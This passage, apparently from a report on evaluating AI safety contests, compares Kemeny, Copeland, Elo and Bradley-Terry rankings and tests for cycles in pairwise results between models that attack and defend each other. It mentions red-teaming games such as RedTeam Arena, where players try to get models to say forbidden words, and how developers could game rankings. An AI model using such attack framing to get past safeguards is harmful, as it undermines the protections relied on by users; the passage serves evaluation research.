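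One missing pairing can overturn the Kemeny order. Suppose D, last in the Kemeny order, had never played A, which beat it by 38 points. A missing pair has no margin to overrule, so the order D, C, A, B now overrules only 34 points, from B's wins over C and D, while the old best order still overrules 54. D moves from last place to first by skipping one match that it would have lost. Kemeny's method now places D above A because D beat C and C beat A, and there is no direct result between D and A to count against this.

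Copeland's ranking changes less. If a missing pair counts as a tie, B has 2 points, A and D have 1.5 and C has 1, so D rises from joint third to joint second. If it gives neither side any points, B has 2 points and the others have 1 each. The ranking therefore depends on which convention the organiser chooses.

*From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* adapts Kemeny's and Slater's methods to incomplete data. It also describes how such methods have difficulty meeting self-consistent monotonicity, which roughly requires that a system with better results against stronger opponents not rank lower.

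Gaps in the results do less harm when the organiser plans them than when they depend on who expected to lose. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six language models rank each other's answers and combined the rankings by Kemeny's method. When each judge ranked only three of the six models, in a pattern designed to keep all the models well connected, the results agreed with human preferences about as well as they did with full rankings.

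Unequal numbers of contests mainly affect Kemeny's method. Suppose A beat B by 8 to 2, B beat C by 110 to 90 and C beat A by 112 to 88. In percentage points, the margins are 60, 10 and 12, so the Kemeny order is C, A, B. In numbers of contests, the margins are 6, 20 and 24, so the order is B, C, A. Using percentages gives the ten contests between A and B far too much influence. Counting contests avoids that, but lets a developer increase the weight of a favourable pairing by asking for more matches. Copeland's method ties all three systems either way, and it gives A a full point for an 8–2 win that could easily be luck. The best remedy is to fix the same number of contests for every pair in advance.

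### What a developer can gain

Even with a full schedule, developers can choose which opponents to prepare for, and the two methods reward different preparation. Under Copeland's method, close pairings are the best targets. If D raised its share against B from 45% to 51%, a change of 12 contests in 200, it would move from joint third to joint first, but only from fourth to third in the Kemeny order. Under Kemeny's method, developers can gain by widening a clear win. If C raised its share against A from 70% to 80%, it would move from last to first, while its Copeland score would not change.

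Gordienko and colleagues measured a related kind of gaming in ordinary benchmarks, where each task acts as a voter. They asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top, assuming a perfect score on each of those tasks and no change on the rest. One criterion for the top was to do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. Another was the best mean win rate. The medians over all models were:

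| Benchmark | At least half the tasks against each rival | Best mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 12 tasks | 22 tasks |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 29 subjects | 44.5 subjects |

Copeland's and Kemeny's methods both put a system that beats all others first. Apart from ties, the middle column is therefore an upper limit on the effort needed to rank first under either method. Both are easier to target than the mean win rate, because a developer who has won half of the tasks against every rival doesn't need the remaining tasks to rank first. In an indirect safety contest, attackers replace tasks, so a defender's developer who knows half of the attackers in advance may know enough to get the system ranked first. Organisers therefore have a reason to keep some attackers secret, whichever method they use.

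### Comparisons on AI data

In an early comparison of voting rules on AI data, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) ranked eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, with each game as a voter. Their published Copeland and Kemeny rankings differ only in the order of two agents. Copeland's method puts Dueling DDQN fourth and A3C fifth, and Kemeny's reverses them.

This is not a real disagreement, because the two agents tied head to head and had 3.5 Copeland points each, and the researchers broke ties at random. Swapping the two doesn't change the Kemeny score either. The other agents scored 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 0, so there was no cycle, and the methods had to agree on the rest of the order. They must also agree on the order of the top six of the 25 language models that Lanctot and colleagues ranked on a benchmark, because each of the six beats every model below it.

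Lanctot and colleagues' third test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, from a website with 52,958 human players. They ranked the players on about nine tenths of the games, then used the ranking to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000. They repeated this for 50 random splits of the games. Copeland's method had the lowest error of all the methods and clearly beat Elo ratings. They suggest that Copeland's method may have an advantage because, unlike Elo, it doesn't have to fit win probabilities.

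However, the researchers did not test Kemeny's method. Copeland's was the only method they tried that always picks a Condorcet winner. The data were also very unlike those from a safety contest. Players averaged about four games each, and fewer than one pair in 2,000 had ever met. The researchers counted a pair with equal results as a tie, which would include pairs that never met. A player's score is then the number of opponents the player beat minus the number that beat the player. Copeland's method may predict well with data this sparse and still not be the best choice for ten systems that all play each other.

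Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on language models. For each question, they measured how well the combined ranking of six models matched the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. On their main set of questions, the average Pearson correlation was 0.367 for Kemeny and 0.342 for Copeland, and the average Kendall correlation was 0.362 and 0.322, respectively. They prefer Kemeny's method, which also did well on their other datasets. But the differences are small compared with the variation between questions (standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.54), and agreement with voters' preferences is not evidence about safety.

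The choice of method matters less when there is plenty of data and the systems differ clearly. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods, including several voting rules, to 20 models that each attempted the questions from four mathematics contests 80 times. Depending on the contest, 19 to 34 of the other methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy did. The methods differed more when only one attempt per question was used. These models answered the same questions and did not attack each other, so there was less scope for a model to do unusually well or badly against a particular opponent.

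### Choosing between them

None of these comparisons shows that one method identifies safer systems. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants a ranking to reflect.

Copeland's method suits an evaluator who trusts the results showing which system won each contest more than the margins, perhaps because the judge is unreliable or attackers repeat themselves. It is easy to explain to a developer, and a new entrant or a single extreme result has only a limited effect. But the evaluator has to accept ties in every cycle and give C's 92% win over A the same credit as B's 55% win over D.

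Copeland's method ignores the margin of each win, which is a serious drawback in a safety contest, where a buyer often most needs to know whether a system fails occasionally or almost always. Kemeny's method counts the margins and usually gives a complete order. But it can place a system above two others that beat it, and a missing match can move a system from last place to first. Kemeny's method is the better choice if every pair has met equally often and the organiser has corrected the margins for repeated attacks. Otherwise, Copeland's ties are easier to defend than an order that depends on one doubtful margin.

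## What do Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings do with a cycle?

The website Chatbot Arena uses neither Copeland's method nor Kemeny's. Like chess federations, it gives each competitor a rating and sorts by it. Most such ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a positive strength π(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, if A has strength 6, B has 2 and C has 1, A beats B in 75% of contests, B beats C in 67% and A beats C in 86%. The odds are 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, so A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*).

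A system's rating is the logarithm of its strength, x(i) = ln π(i). In terms of ratings the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(x(j) − x(i))),

so only the difference between two ratings matters. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, on which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

### Elo as a running update

There are two ways to find the ratings. An organiser can fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once, by choosing the ratings that make those results most probable. Elo's method instead adjusts the ratings after every contest:

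new rating of i = old rating of i + k × (result − P(i beats j)).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, k is a constant (often 32), and j's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 32, the winner takes 16 points from the loser when two equally rated systems meet. A system rated 400 points above its opponent gains 3 points if it wins and drops 29 if it loses.

If the results follow the Bradley-Terry model, this simple update works well. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that it learns the strengths at a rate competitive with the best methods known. But the ratings depend on the order of the contests. Suppose that three systems start at 1,500 points, and A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A. With k = 32, C finishes on 1,500.8, B on 1,500.7 and A on 1,498.5. If C beats A first, then A beats B and B beats C, B leads and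 C is last. A ranked list would not show how small these differences are.

### When a unique fit exists

Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change any predictions, so organisers have to choose a reference point, such as an average rating of zero. Two problems can still arise after that.

If the systems fall into two groups that never met, the ratings of one group can't be compared with those of the other. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that a chain of pairings linking all the systems is enough for a unique solution, even when there are cycles. That theorem concerns true win probabilities, and a finite set of results must meet a stricter condition. If one system won all its contests, raising its rating always makes the results more probable, so no finite rating is best. The same is true of a group of systems that won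 every contest against the rest. A unique fit therefore requires that, however the systems are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one contest against the other.

Cycles help the results meet this condition. If every pair of systems met once, the model would have a finite fit only if some cycle ran through all the systems. With hundreds of contests per pair, most systems win at least a few against each opponent, so the condition rarely fails.

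### One number cannot represent a cycle

Like averages, Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings cannot show a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of contests. A then beats C in 40% of contests, but a model that matched the first two results would put that chance at 69%, because it multiplies the odds of A beating B by the odds of B beating C.

The best fit gives the three systems equal ratings and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. The fit is the same with 200 contests per pair as with two million, and it stays the same even if each system wins 90% of its contests against the next one. Three evenly matched systems would also get these ratings, so a reader who sees only the ratings cannot distinguish a strong cycle from a three-way tie.

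Hamilton and colleagues describe a way to measure what the ratings leave out, by splitting the table of log-odds for each result into two parts. The first part consists of differences between ratings, where a system's rating is its average log-odds. The second consists entirely of cycles, which no single set of ratings can represent. In the four-system example, the first part accounts for only about 7% of the sum of the squared log-odds, and the cyclic part accounts for the rest.

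### With equal schedules, the order is that of total wins

Let w(i, j) be the number of contests that i won against j, n(i, j) the number they held, and p(i, j) the model's probability that i beats j. The logarithm of the probability of all the results is

sum over all pairs of [w(i, j) × ln p(i, j) + w(j, i) × ln p(j, i)],

apart from a constant. At the best fit, a small change in any rating makes no difference to this total. Raising x(i) slightly changes ln p(i, j) at the rate 1 − p(i, j) and ln p(j, i) at the rate −p(i, j). Setting the combined effect to zero gives, for every system i,

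total wins of i = sum over all opponents j of n(i, j) × p(i, j).

So the fitted model predicts each system's total number of wins exactly, although it can be badly wrong about whom the system beat.

Suppose that every pair met n times, and that i has a higher rating than k. Under the model, i then has a better chance than k against every third system, and a better than even chance against k. The right-hand side is therefore larger for i than for k, so i must have more total wins. By the same argument, equal ratings mean equal wins. With an equal schedule, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins or, equivalently, of average win rates.

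In the four-system example, that order is C, A, D, B. The ratings, on the Elo scale, are +26, +16, −16 and −26, and the fit looks like this:

| Result | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 92% | 52% |
| A against B | 82% | 56% |
| A against D | 69% | 55% |
| D against C | 65% | 44% |
| B against C | 62% | 43% |
| B against D | 55% | 48% |

The model predicts the wrong winner in three of the six pairs, and all its predictions are close to even. It averages over the cycles without selecting which results to overrule. The resulting order does fairly well by Kemeny's standard, overruling 64 points of margin compared with 54 for the Kemeny order, but the method is not designed to minimise that total.

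The link with total wins also explains why a rating can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. A 2023 paper by Lanctot and colleagues gives an example with three competitors and five sports. C finishes ahead of A in three sports and ahead of B in three, so C is the Condorcet winner. A finishes ahead of B in four. A and C therefore have six wins each and B has three, so Elo rates A and C equally. A 2025 paper by Lanctot and colleagues gives a more extreme case, in which five voters prefer C to each rival by 3 to 2 but all prefer A to B. Elo then puts A above C, because A has seven wins and C has six.

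Neither example contains a cycle, so Copeland's and Kemeny's methods give the order C, A, B in each. Whether Elo's answer is a mistake depends on the purpose. A did much better than C against B, and an evaluator who cares about performance against the whole field may want to reward that. But in a contest with an equal schedule, Elo ratings reproduce the order of the averages, which are easier to compute and explain.

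### Unequal schedules

When some pairs meet more often than others, the ratings can rank systems differently from their total wins. This is often an advantage, because the ratings account for the strength of a system's opponents and a plain average of its results does not. If the true log-odds are exact differences between ratings, the schedule doesn't affect the ratings in the long run.

With a cycle, the ratings depend on the schedule of contests. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the log-odds are not exact differences between ratings, at least two schedules lead to different long-run ratings. Their proof uses schedules with no loops, where the rating gap between two systems is the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. In the three-system cycle, if C and A never meet, the path runs from A through B to C, so A comes first and C last. Whichever pairing is left out,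 the system that would have won it comes last.

This can happen even when every pair has met. Suppose A beats B by 120 to 80 and B beats C by 120 to 80, but C and A meet only 20 times and C wins by 12 to 8. The fitted model rates A about 105 Elo points above C and gives A a 65% chance of beating it, although C won 60% of their contests. If C and A had also met 200 times and C had still won 60%, all three would have the same rating. Pairing opponents of similar rating, a common practice in games, makes the schedule depend on earlier results, and the ratings may then never settle.

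Public leaderboards have very uneven schedules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of two million Chatbot Arena contests between 243 models, found that a few providers had disproportionate access to data and testing. LMArena, which runs the site, now uses ranking software that gives extra weight to models with fewer contests. This should reduce the imbalance, but the ratings still cannot represent a cycle.

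### Copies of a middle system

Near-copies of a system can distort the ratings even when every pair of systems meets equally often. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B in 55% of contests, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. There is no cycle, but the odds don't multiply along the chain from A to C as the Bradley-Terry model requires. With one B, the fitted model gives A about a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, that prediction falls to 63%, although A still beats C in 90% of contests.

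This happens because the fitting equations require the model to match each system's total wins, and most of A's and C's contests are now close ones against copies of B. The model can match those totals only by bringing A's and C's ratings closer together, so it fits the single pairing between them less well. The order is still A, B, C, so the ranks are unaffected, but an estimate of how often A's attacks on C will succeed would be far off if it were based on the rating gap.

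### A comparison of rating systems on language models

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares four rating systems in practice. Two are a full Bradley-Terry fit and Elo's running update. The third, Glicko, extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. In the fourth, imaginary walkers keep moving between models, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen contest, and a model ranks higher the more walkers visit it.

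They used two sets of human judgements. The Chatbot Arena data contained 244,978 contests between 57 models, with anything from 954 to 30,416 per model. The other set, SLAM, had 2,858 contests between 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model. One test looked at chains in which model i beat j and j beat k, and counted how often the ranking put the three in that order. Another fitted the ratings to three quarters of the contests and used them to predict the rest, with a score from 0 to 1:

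| | Chains kept, Arena | Chains kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random walkers | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On SLAM, where the schedule was almost even, all four predicted about equally well. The Bradley-Terry ranking there had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by win rate, as expected from the fitting equations, compared with 0.91 on the uneven Arena data.

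Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo for language models, despite its good predictions on the Arena data, because it is unstable. Its results depend heavily on k. To remove the effect of contest order, they ran Elo on 10,000 random orderings of the SLAM data, but repeating the procedure gave a different ranking. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small, balanced sets of contests and Glicko for large, uneven ones. Safety contests usually form small, balanced sets, but the comparison included neither Copeland's nor Kemeny's method and measured agreement with human preferences, not safety.

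### RedTeam Arena

Ratings of this kind have also served for red-teaming. In September 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, launched a public game in which people tried to get language models to say forbidden words. As LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) explains, the leaderboard treated each round as a contest between a player and a combination of a model and a prompt. It used an "extended Elo" rating:

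P(player wins) = e^(player) / (e^(player) + e^(model + prompt)),

where each word stands for a rating. Ordinary Elo would have needed a separate rating for every combination. With 20 models and 100 prompts that makes 2,000 ratings, while the extended version needs only 120 and can tell a difficult prompt from a resistant model. After each round, the software adjusted the ratings much as Elo does.

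This compares the models only indirectly, since they never faced each other. The formula assumes that a model with a higher rating is harder for every player to break on any given prompt. It therefore rules out cycles in advance, as does the first section's assumption that no attacker suits one defender better than another. If some players specialise in particular models, the ratings average over their differences. If every player had faced every model equally often on the same prompts, the ratings would have put the models in the same order as their attack success rates.

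There are other reasons not to read the leaderboard as a safety ranking. LMSYS considered easily persuaded models more controllable, not worse. Its definition of the outcome also counts a round the player forfeited as a win for the player, which may be an error in the text.

LMSYS promised to release the data after a short delay and to publish a paper on the method. The Chatbot Arena team became independent as LMArena that same month and later listed red-teaming among the areas it had expanded into. But in October 2026, the announcement on LMArena's current website, *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, still described both the data and the paper as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the game is still running. Without the data, outsiders cannot check whether the models' results contained cycles.

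### Ratings with more than one dimension

One way to represent cycles is to give each system more numbers, but not every extra number helps. Ameli and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model by dividing each rating difference by a quantity specific to the pair, which reflects how the two systems' performances vary together. This could correct the 63% prediction in the example with copies, because it lets some rating differences count for more than others. But the system with the higher average rating is still the favourite in every pair, so the model cannot represent a cycle.

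Multi-dimensional Elo, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, can. In its simplest form, each system has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of i beating j are

r(i) − r(j) + x(i) · y(j) − y(i) · x(j).

For a cycle in which each system wins 60% of its contests against the next, all three ratings r can be zero. If A has the additional numbers (0.68, 0), B has (−0.34, 0.59) and C has (−0.34, −0.59), the log-odds of A beating B are 0.68 × 0.59 − 0 × (−0.34) = 0.40, a 60% chance of winning. The log-odds are the same for B beating C and C beating A. The last two terms of the formula generated the four-system example, so this model can reproduce all six of its results. Larger fields may need more than one pair of numbers per system.

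Such a model predicts contests better, but it doesn't produce a ranking. It represents a cycle by predicting that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so an organiser who wants a list still has to decide how to order the three. Sorting by r alone would leave them tied. Lanctot and colleagues add that the method, like ordinary Elo, can be manipulated by entering copies of a system.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

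The other fix keeps one rating per system but changes the quantity that the fit minimises. The Bradley-Terry model penalises every result that goes against the ratings, and the penalty grows without limit as the rating gap widens. Kemeny's method counts each contradicted result once, whatever the gap. This count is hard to minimise by adjusting the ratings, because it stays constant under small changes and jumps when two systems swap places.

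Soft Condorcet Optimization, from the 2025 paper by Lanctot and colleagues, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For each contest that i won against j, the penalty is

1 / (1 + e^((θ(i) − θ(j))/τ)),

where θ is the rating and τ sets how gradual the curve is. The penalty is close to 0 if i is well above j and close to 1 if it is well below. When the ratings are far apart, the total is therefore almost the number of contests that the order contradicts, which Kemeny's method minimises. A computer can start with equal ratings and improve them in small steps.

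The paper proves that a Condorcet winner has the highest rating allowed when the total is as low as possible. The ratings need a limit because the winner's would otherwise rise forever. In the example where Elo put A above the Condorcet winner C, the new method's ranking is C, A, B. However, adjusting the ratings in small steps can end at a total that is not the lowest, so the theorem does not guarantee that the computer will give a Condorcet winner the highest rating.

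Lanctot and colleagues compared the method's orders with exact Kemeny orders for 865 sets of votes with up to ten alternatives, taken from a public archive of elections, sports results and other rankings. The average share of pairs that the two orders placed differently was 0 for two or three alternatives, 0.5% for four, 4.3% for six and 2.3% for ten, or about one pair in 45. When there was a Condorcet winner, the method put it first in at least 94% of cases in each size group.

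These are good approximations, but a contest with ten or twenty systems doesn't need one, since a computer can find the exact Kemeny order in seconds. The method is more useful for large fields with many missing pairings. On the Diplomacy games from the earlier comparison of voting rules, it misplaced an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each new game, while Elo and Copeland's method both misplaced 8.34. Copeland's method no longer beat Elo as it had in the 2023 test, perhaps because the researchers divided the games slightly differently and fitted Elo to all the training games at once.

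Symmetry is a problem for this method too. In a cycle of three systems with equal margins, three orders tie for the lowest total. If the computer starts from equal ratings and uses all the results at every step, the ratings never change. If it uses a random sample at each step, as the researchers usually did, the ratings can move by chance towards one of the three orders. Readers of the published ranking would then be unable to see that the tie had been broken arbitrarily.

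## How can a real cycle be told from one caused by chance?

A pairwise matrix records the results of a limited number of contests. If two systems are close, the weaker one may come out ahead by luck, and one such reversal can turn a consistent order into a cycle.

Suppose three systems are equally good, so every contest between them is a coin toss. If no pair ends in a tie, the three pairings have 2³ = 8 equally likely outcomes. Six put the systems in order and two are cycles, one in each direction, so chance alone produces a cycle in a quarter of tournaments. More contests do not reduce this share. After 2,000 contests per pair the margins are smaller, but either system is still equally likely to be ahead.

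Biologists use the same baseline to study whether animals choose consistently. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* offered female fish three males, two at a time, and counted their choices as consistent only if orders without a cycle occurred significantly more often than the six times in eight expected by chance.

With more systems, chance cycles are almost certain. Ten equally strong systems form 120 groups of three, and on average 30 of these will be cycles. Real differences in strength make chance cycles rarer, but only if there are enough contests to detect those differences. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 52% against B and 54% against C, and B's is 52% against C. With 200 contests per pair, the results form a cycle about 11% of the time. With 2,000, they do so about 0.1% of the time.

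### Sampling error in the four-system example

If a system has a probability p of winning each contest, its share of wins in n independent contests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For evenly matched systems, this is 3.5 percentage points with 200 contests and 11 points with 20. The table gives the probability that a system with no real advantage would do at least as well as the winner did. For 20 contests, the shares are rounded to whole wins, so 62% becomes 12 wins.

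| Result | With 200 contests | With 20 contests |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A (92%) | below 0.001% | 0.02% |
| A beats B (82%) | below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| A beats D (69%) | below 0.001% | 6% |
| D beats C (65%) | about 0.001% | 13% |
| B beats C (62%) | 0.04% | 25% |
| B beats D (55%) | 9% | 41% |

With 200 contests per pair, B's 62% against C is clearly above 50%, so the cycle of A, B and C can be treated as real. The cycle of A, D and C can too. B's 55% against D could easily be luck, so the order of B and D is undecided, and so is the third cycle, which includes all four systems. If B's true chance of beating D is 55%, the organiser needs roughly 600 contests between them for an 80% chance of showing that B's chance exceeds 50%.

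With 20 contests per pair, even B's win over C is doubtful. The same percentages then provide no good evidence for any particular cycle.

These figures treat each contest as a coin toss, which exaggerates the role of luck when both systems attack equally often and most attacks fail. In Security Arena, Opus 4.6 won 118 of its 210 contests with GPT-5.4, and a fair coin would do at least as well about 4% of the time. But 16 of Opus's 105 attacks succeeded, compared with 3 of GPT-5.4's 105. If the two had the same attack success rate, a gap this large in Opus's favour would occur about 0.2% of the time. In direct contests, organisers should therefore compare the two attack success rates instead of testing the combined share of wins.

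### The weakest link decides

To show that the cycle of A, B and C is real, an organiser must show that A has a better than even chance against B, B against C, and C against A. The straightforward test checks each link separately, say at the 5% level, and accepts the cycle only if all three pass. This test needs no correction for checking three links, because if the cycle is not real, at least one link is false, and that link passes at most 5% of the time.

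The evidence for the whole cycle is therefore only as strong as the evidence for its weakest link. In the example, this is B's win over C, so the relevant probability is 0.04% with 200 contests per pair and 25% with 20. More contests between C and A would not strengthen the evidence for the cycle, because that link is already secure. An organiser who can run extra contests should hold them between B and C and fix their number in advance, because stopping as soon as the result passes the test makes a false pass more likely.

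A cycle that fails this test may still be real. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests assume no cycle exists and look for evidence against that assumption, so failing to find a cycle does not show that the order is consistent. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite assumption, so it can be used to confirm weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if i has at least an even chance of beating j, and j has at least an even chance of beating k, then i has at least an even chance of beating k. This condition rules out cycles of every length.

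For each group of three systems and each direction in which they could form a cycle, Toyoda's test looks at the results that contradict that cycle. If the winner of such a result had a share x of n contests, the result contributes

2n × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))].

The test adds these contributions for each possible cycle and takes the smallest total. If that total exceeds 4.23, every possible cycle fits the data badly enough to be rejected at the 5% level.

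Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60% to 40% in 200 contests. The cycle that fits best contradicts only A's win over C, for a total of 8.1, so the test confirms that the order is consistent. If all three wins are by 55% to 45%, the results still contain no cycle, but the total is only 2.0, which is too small to rule out a real one. An organiser can therefore conclude that there is a cycle, that there is none, or that the data are inconclusive.

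Toyoda proves that the threshold of 4.23 works for any number of systems if each pair has had many contests. In simulations with 100 to 900 contests per pair, the error rate stayed close to 5% even in the least favourable case. The proof assumes that all contests are independent and that every pair has met equally often.

### Searching through many triples

The weakest-link test is valid for a cycle that the organiser named before seeing the results. Searching all 120 groups of three among ten systems creates 120 chances of a false discovery. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each link would have to pass at about 0.04% instead of 5%.

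Correcting for the number of pairs is slightly less demanding and also covers longer cycles. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and either system in a pair could appear to win by chance, so there are 90 possible false wins. If each win must be significant at the 5%/90 level, or about 0.06%, there is at least a 95% chance that all the accepted wins are real, in which case any cycle they form is real too. With 200 contests per pair, a system needs 124 wins (62%) to pass, compared with 113 (56.5%) for a single cycle named in advance. The four-system example has only six pairs, so the threshold is about 0.4%, and B's win over C passes easily.

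### Contests that share prompts or attack methods

All these calculations assume independent contests, but contests that use the same prompt or attack method tend to end the same way. Suppose B and C meet 200 times, but the contests use only 20 prompts, ten times each. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent contests is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of contests, m is the number that share each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0, the 200 contests count in full. If it is 0.3, they are worth about 54, and if it is 1, only 20. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of B's 62% rises to 6.8 points, and a system with no advantage would do as well about 4% of the time. The link still passes when tested on its own but not after a correction for six pairs.

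The safest approach is to treat each prompt or attack method, not each contest, as the unit of evidence. In tests of language-model judges, Liu and colleagues grouped 200 questions into 40 blocks. To estimate uncertainty, they drew whole blocks at random 10,000 times, keeping each block's judgements together, and applied a Bonferroni correction across their comparisons. An organiser can do the same with prompts or with the scenarios in Security Arena. Each scenario supplied five of the 105 contests between each attacker and defender.

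In an indirect contest, thousands of conversations may firmly establish how five particular attackers fared, but they provide only five votes if the organiser wants to generalise to other attackers of the same kind. A consistent attacker agrees with at most two of the three results in a cycle, so the weakest result can have at most two thirds of the votes. Even that share passes a 5% test only with at least 30 attackers, where the probability of getting at least 20 of the 30 votes by chance is 4.9%. A contest with five attackers therefore cannot establish that a cycle would hold for other attackers, however many conversations it includes.

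Pooling different kinds of contest can also mislead. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reexamined an experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles and appeared to violate transitivity. Birnbaum warns that tests on pooled choices can lead to false conclusions if the participants have different true preferences. In a safety contest, pooling scenarios can create a cycle that no single scenario has, just as adding up the votes of consistent attackers can. Such a cycle is real for anyone who wants one ranking across all the scenarios, but a separate ranking for each scenario would be consistent.

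### The coefficient of consistency

The tests so far concern particular cycles. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure for the whole tournament, originally to check whether a judge compares items consistently. It counts cyclic triples, which are groups of three systems where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to language models.

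In any other group of three, exactly one system beats both of the others. A system with s wins does so in s(s − 1)/2 groups. Subtracting these from the total number of groups gives the number of cyclic triples,

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over all systems of s(s − 1)/2.

The largest possible value of T is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / (largest possible T).

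It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many cyclic triples as possible.

In the four-system example, the systems have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are four groups of three, and each of the two systems with two wins accounts for one group without a cycle, so T = 4 − 2 = 2. The cycles are A, B, C and A, D, C. The largest possible number of cycles for four systems is 4 × (16 − 4)/24 = 2, so the coefficient is 0.

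Organisers should compare their coefficient with the distribution they would get if coin tosses decided every contest. Among four equal systems, 24 of the 64 possible tournaments give a coefficient of 0 and another 24 give a coefficient of 1, so even these extreme values could easily arise by chance. The average by chance is 0.5 for four or five systems and 0.25 for ten.

The coefficient also doesn't account for margins, so a cycle of three 51% wins reduces it as much as a cycle of three 90% wins. However, anyone with a published table of wins can calculate it in a minute, because it depends only on the Copeland scores.

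### Splitting the matrix with the Hodge decomposition

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, offer a measure that uses the margins. It splits them into a rankable part and a cyclic part, as Hamilton and colleagues do with log-odds. The name comes from a theorem in geometry, but for a contest in which every pair has met equally often, the calculation is simple:

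1. Add up each system's margins, counting losses as negative, and divide by the number of systems. This is its rating.
2. For each pair, subtract one rating from the other. These differences are the rankable part.
3. Subtract the rankable part from the actual margins. The remainder is the cyclic part.

The ratings from the first step make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. In the four-system example, they are 7.5 for C, 4.5 for A, −4.5 for D and −7.5 for B:

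| Result | Margin | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| C over A | 84 | 3 | 81 |
| A over D | 38 | 9 | 29 |
| B over C | 24 | −15 | 39 |
| B over D | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| D over C | 30 | −12 | 42 |

In the cyclic part, every system's gains and losses cancel out. For example, A gains 52 points against B and 29 against D and loses 81 to C. The cyclic part accounts for 96% of the sum of the squared margins, and the rankable part accounts for the other 4%. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A large remainder means that the ratings explain little of the results. Here the ratings give the order C, A, D, B, which is also the order of average win rates, and the large remainder is a reason not to rely on it.

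If some pairs have not met, the method also separates cycles of three from longer cycles that contain no cycle of three. When every pair has met, any cyclic part of the results can be built from cycles of three.

Chance alone always leaves some remainder, so the next step is to test whether the remainder is too large to be noise. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, turn the sum of squared remainders into a formal test. They developed it for numerical scores and discuss an extension to wins and losses. In a rough version for the example, which has 200 contests per pair, luck gives each margin a variance of at most 50 squared points, and four systems leave three independent ways for results to depart from the ratings. Luck alone should therefore produce a sum of squares of about 150, but the actual sum is 13,560.

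With 20 contests per pair, chance alone would produce about 1,500, so the cyclic part is still highly significant, even though B's win over C is no longer significant on its own. Combining all six pairs gives the test this power, but it also means the test does not identify which systems form a cycle.

Counting cyclic triples discards much of this information. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added two overlapping cycles of three. The triple count detected the misfit in 7.8% of runs, barely above the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The test based on the remainder detected it in 81.8%.

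A cyclic part can be significant even when no chain of wins returns to its start. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) distinguishes weak, strong and linear transitivity, in increasing order of strictness. A cyclic part violates linear transitivity, which requires the results to be exact differences between ratings. In the previous section's example, where A beats B in 55% of contests, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%, the order A, B, C agrees with every result, yet the cyclic part accounts for 22% of the sum of the squared margins.

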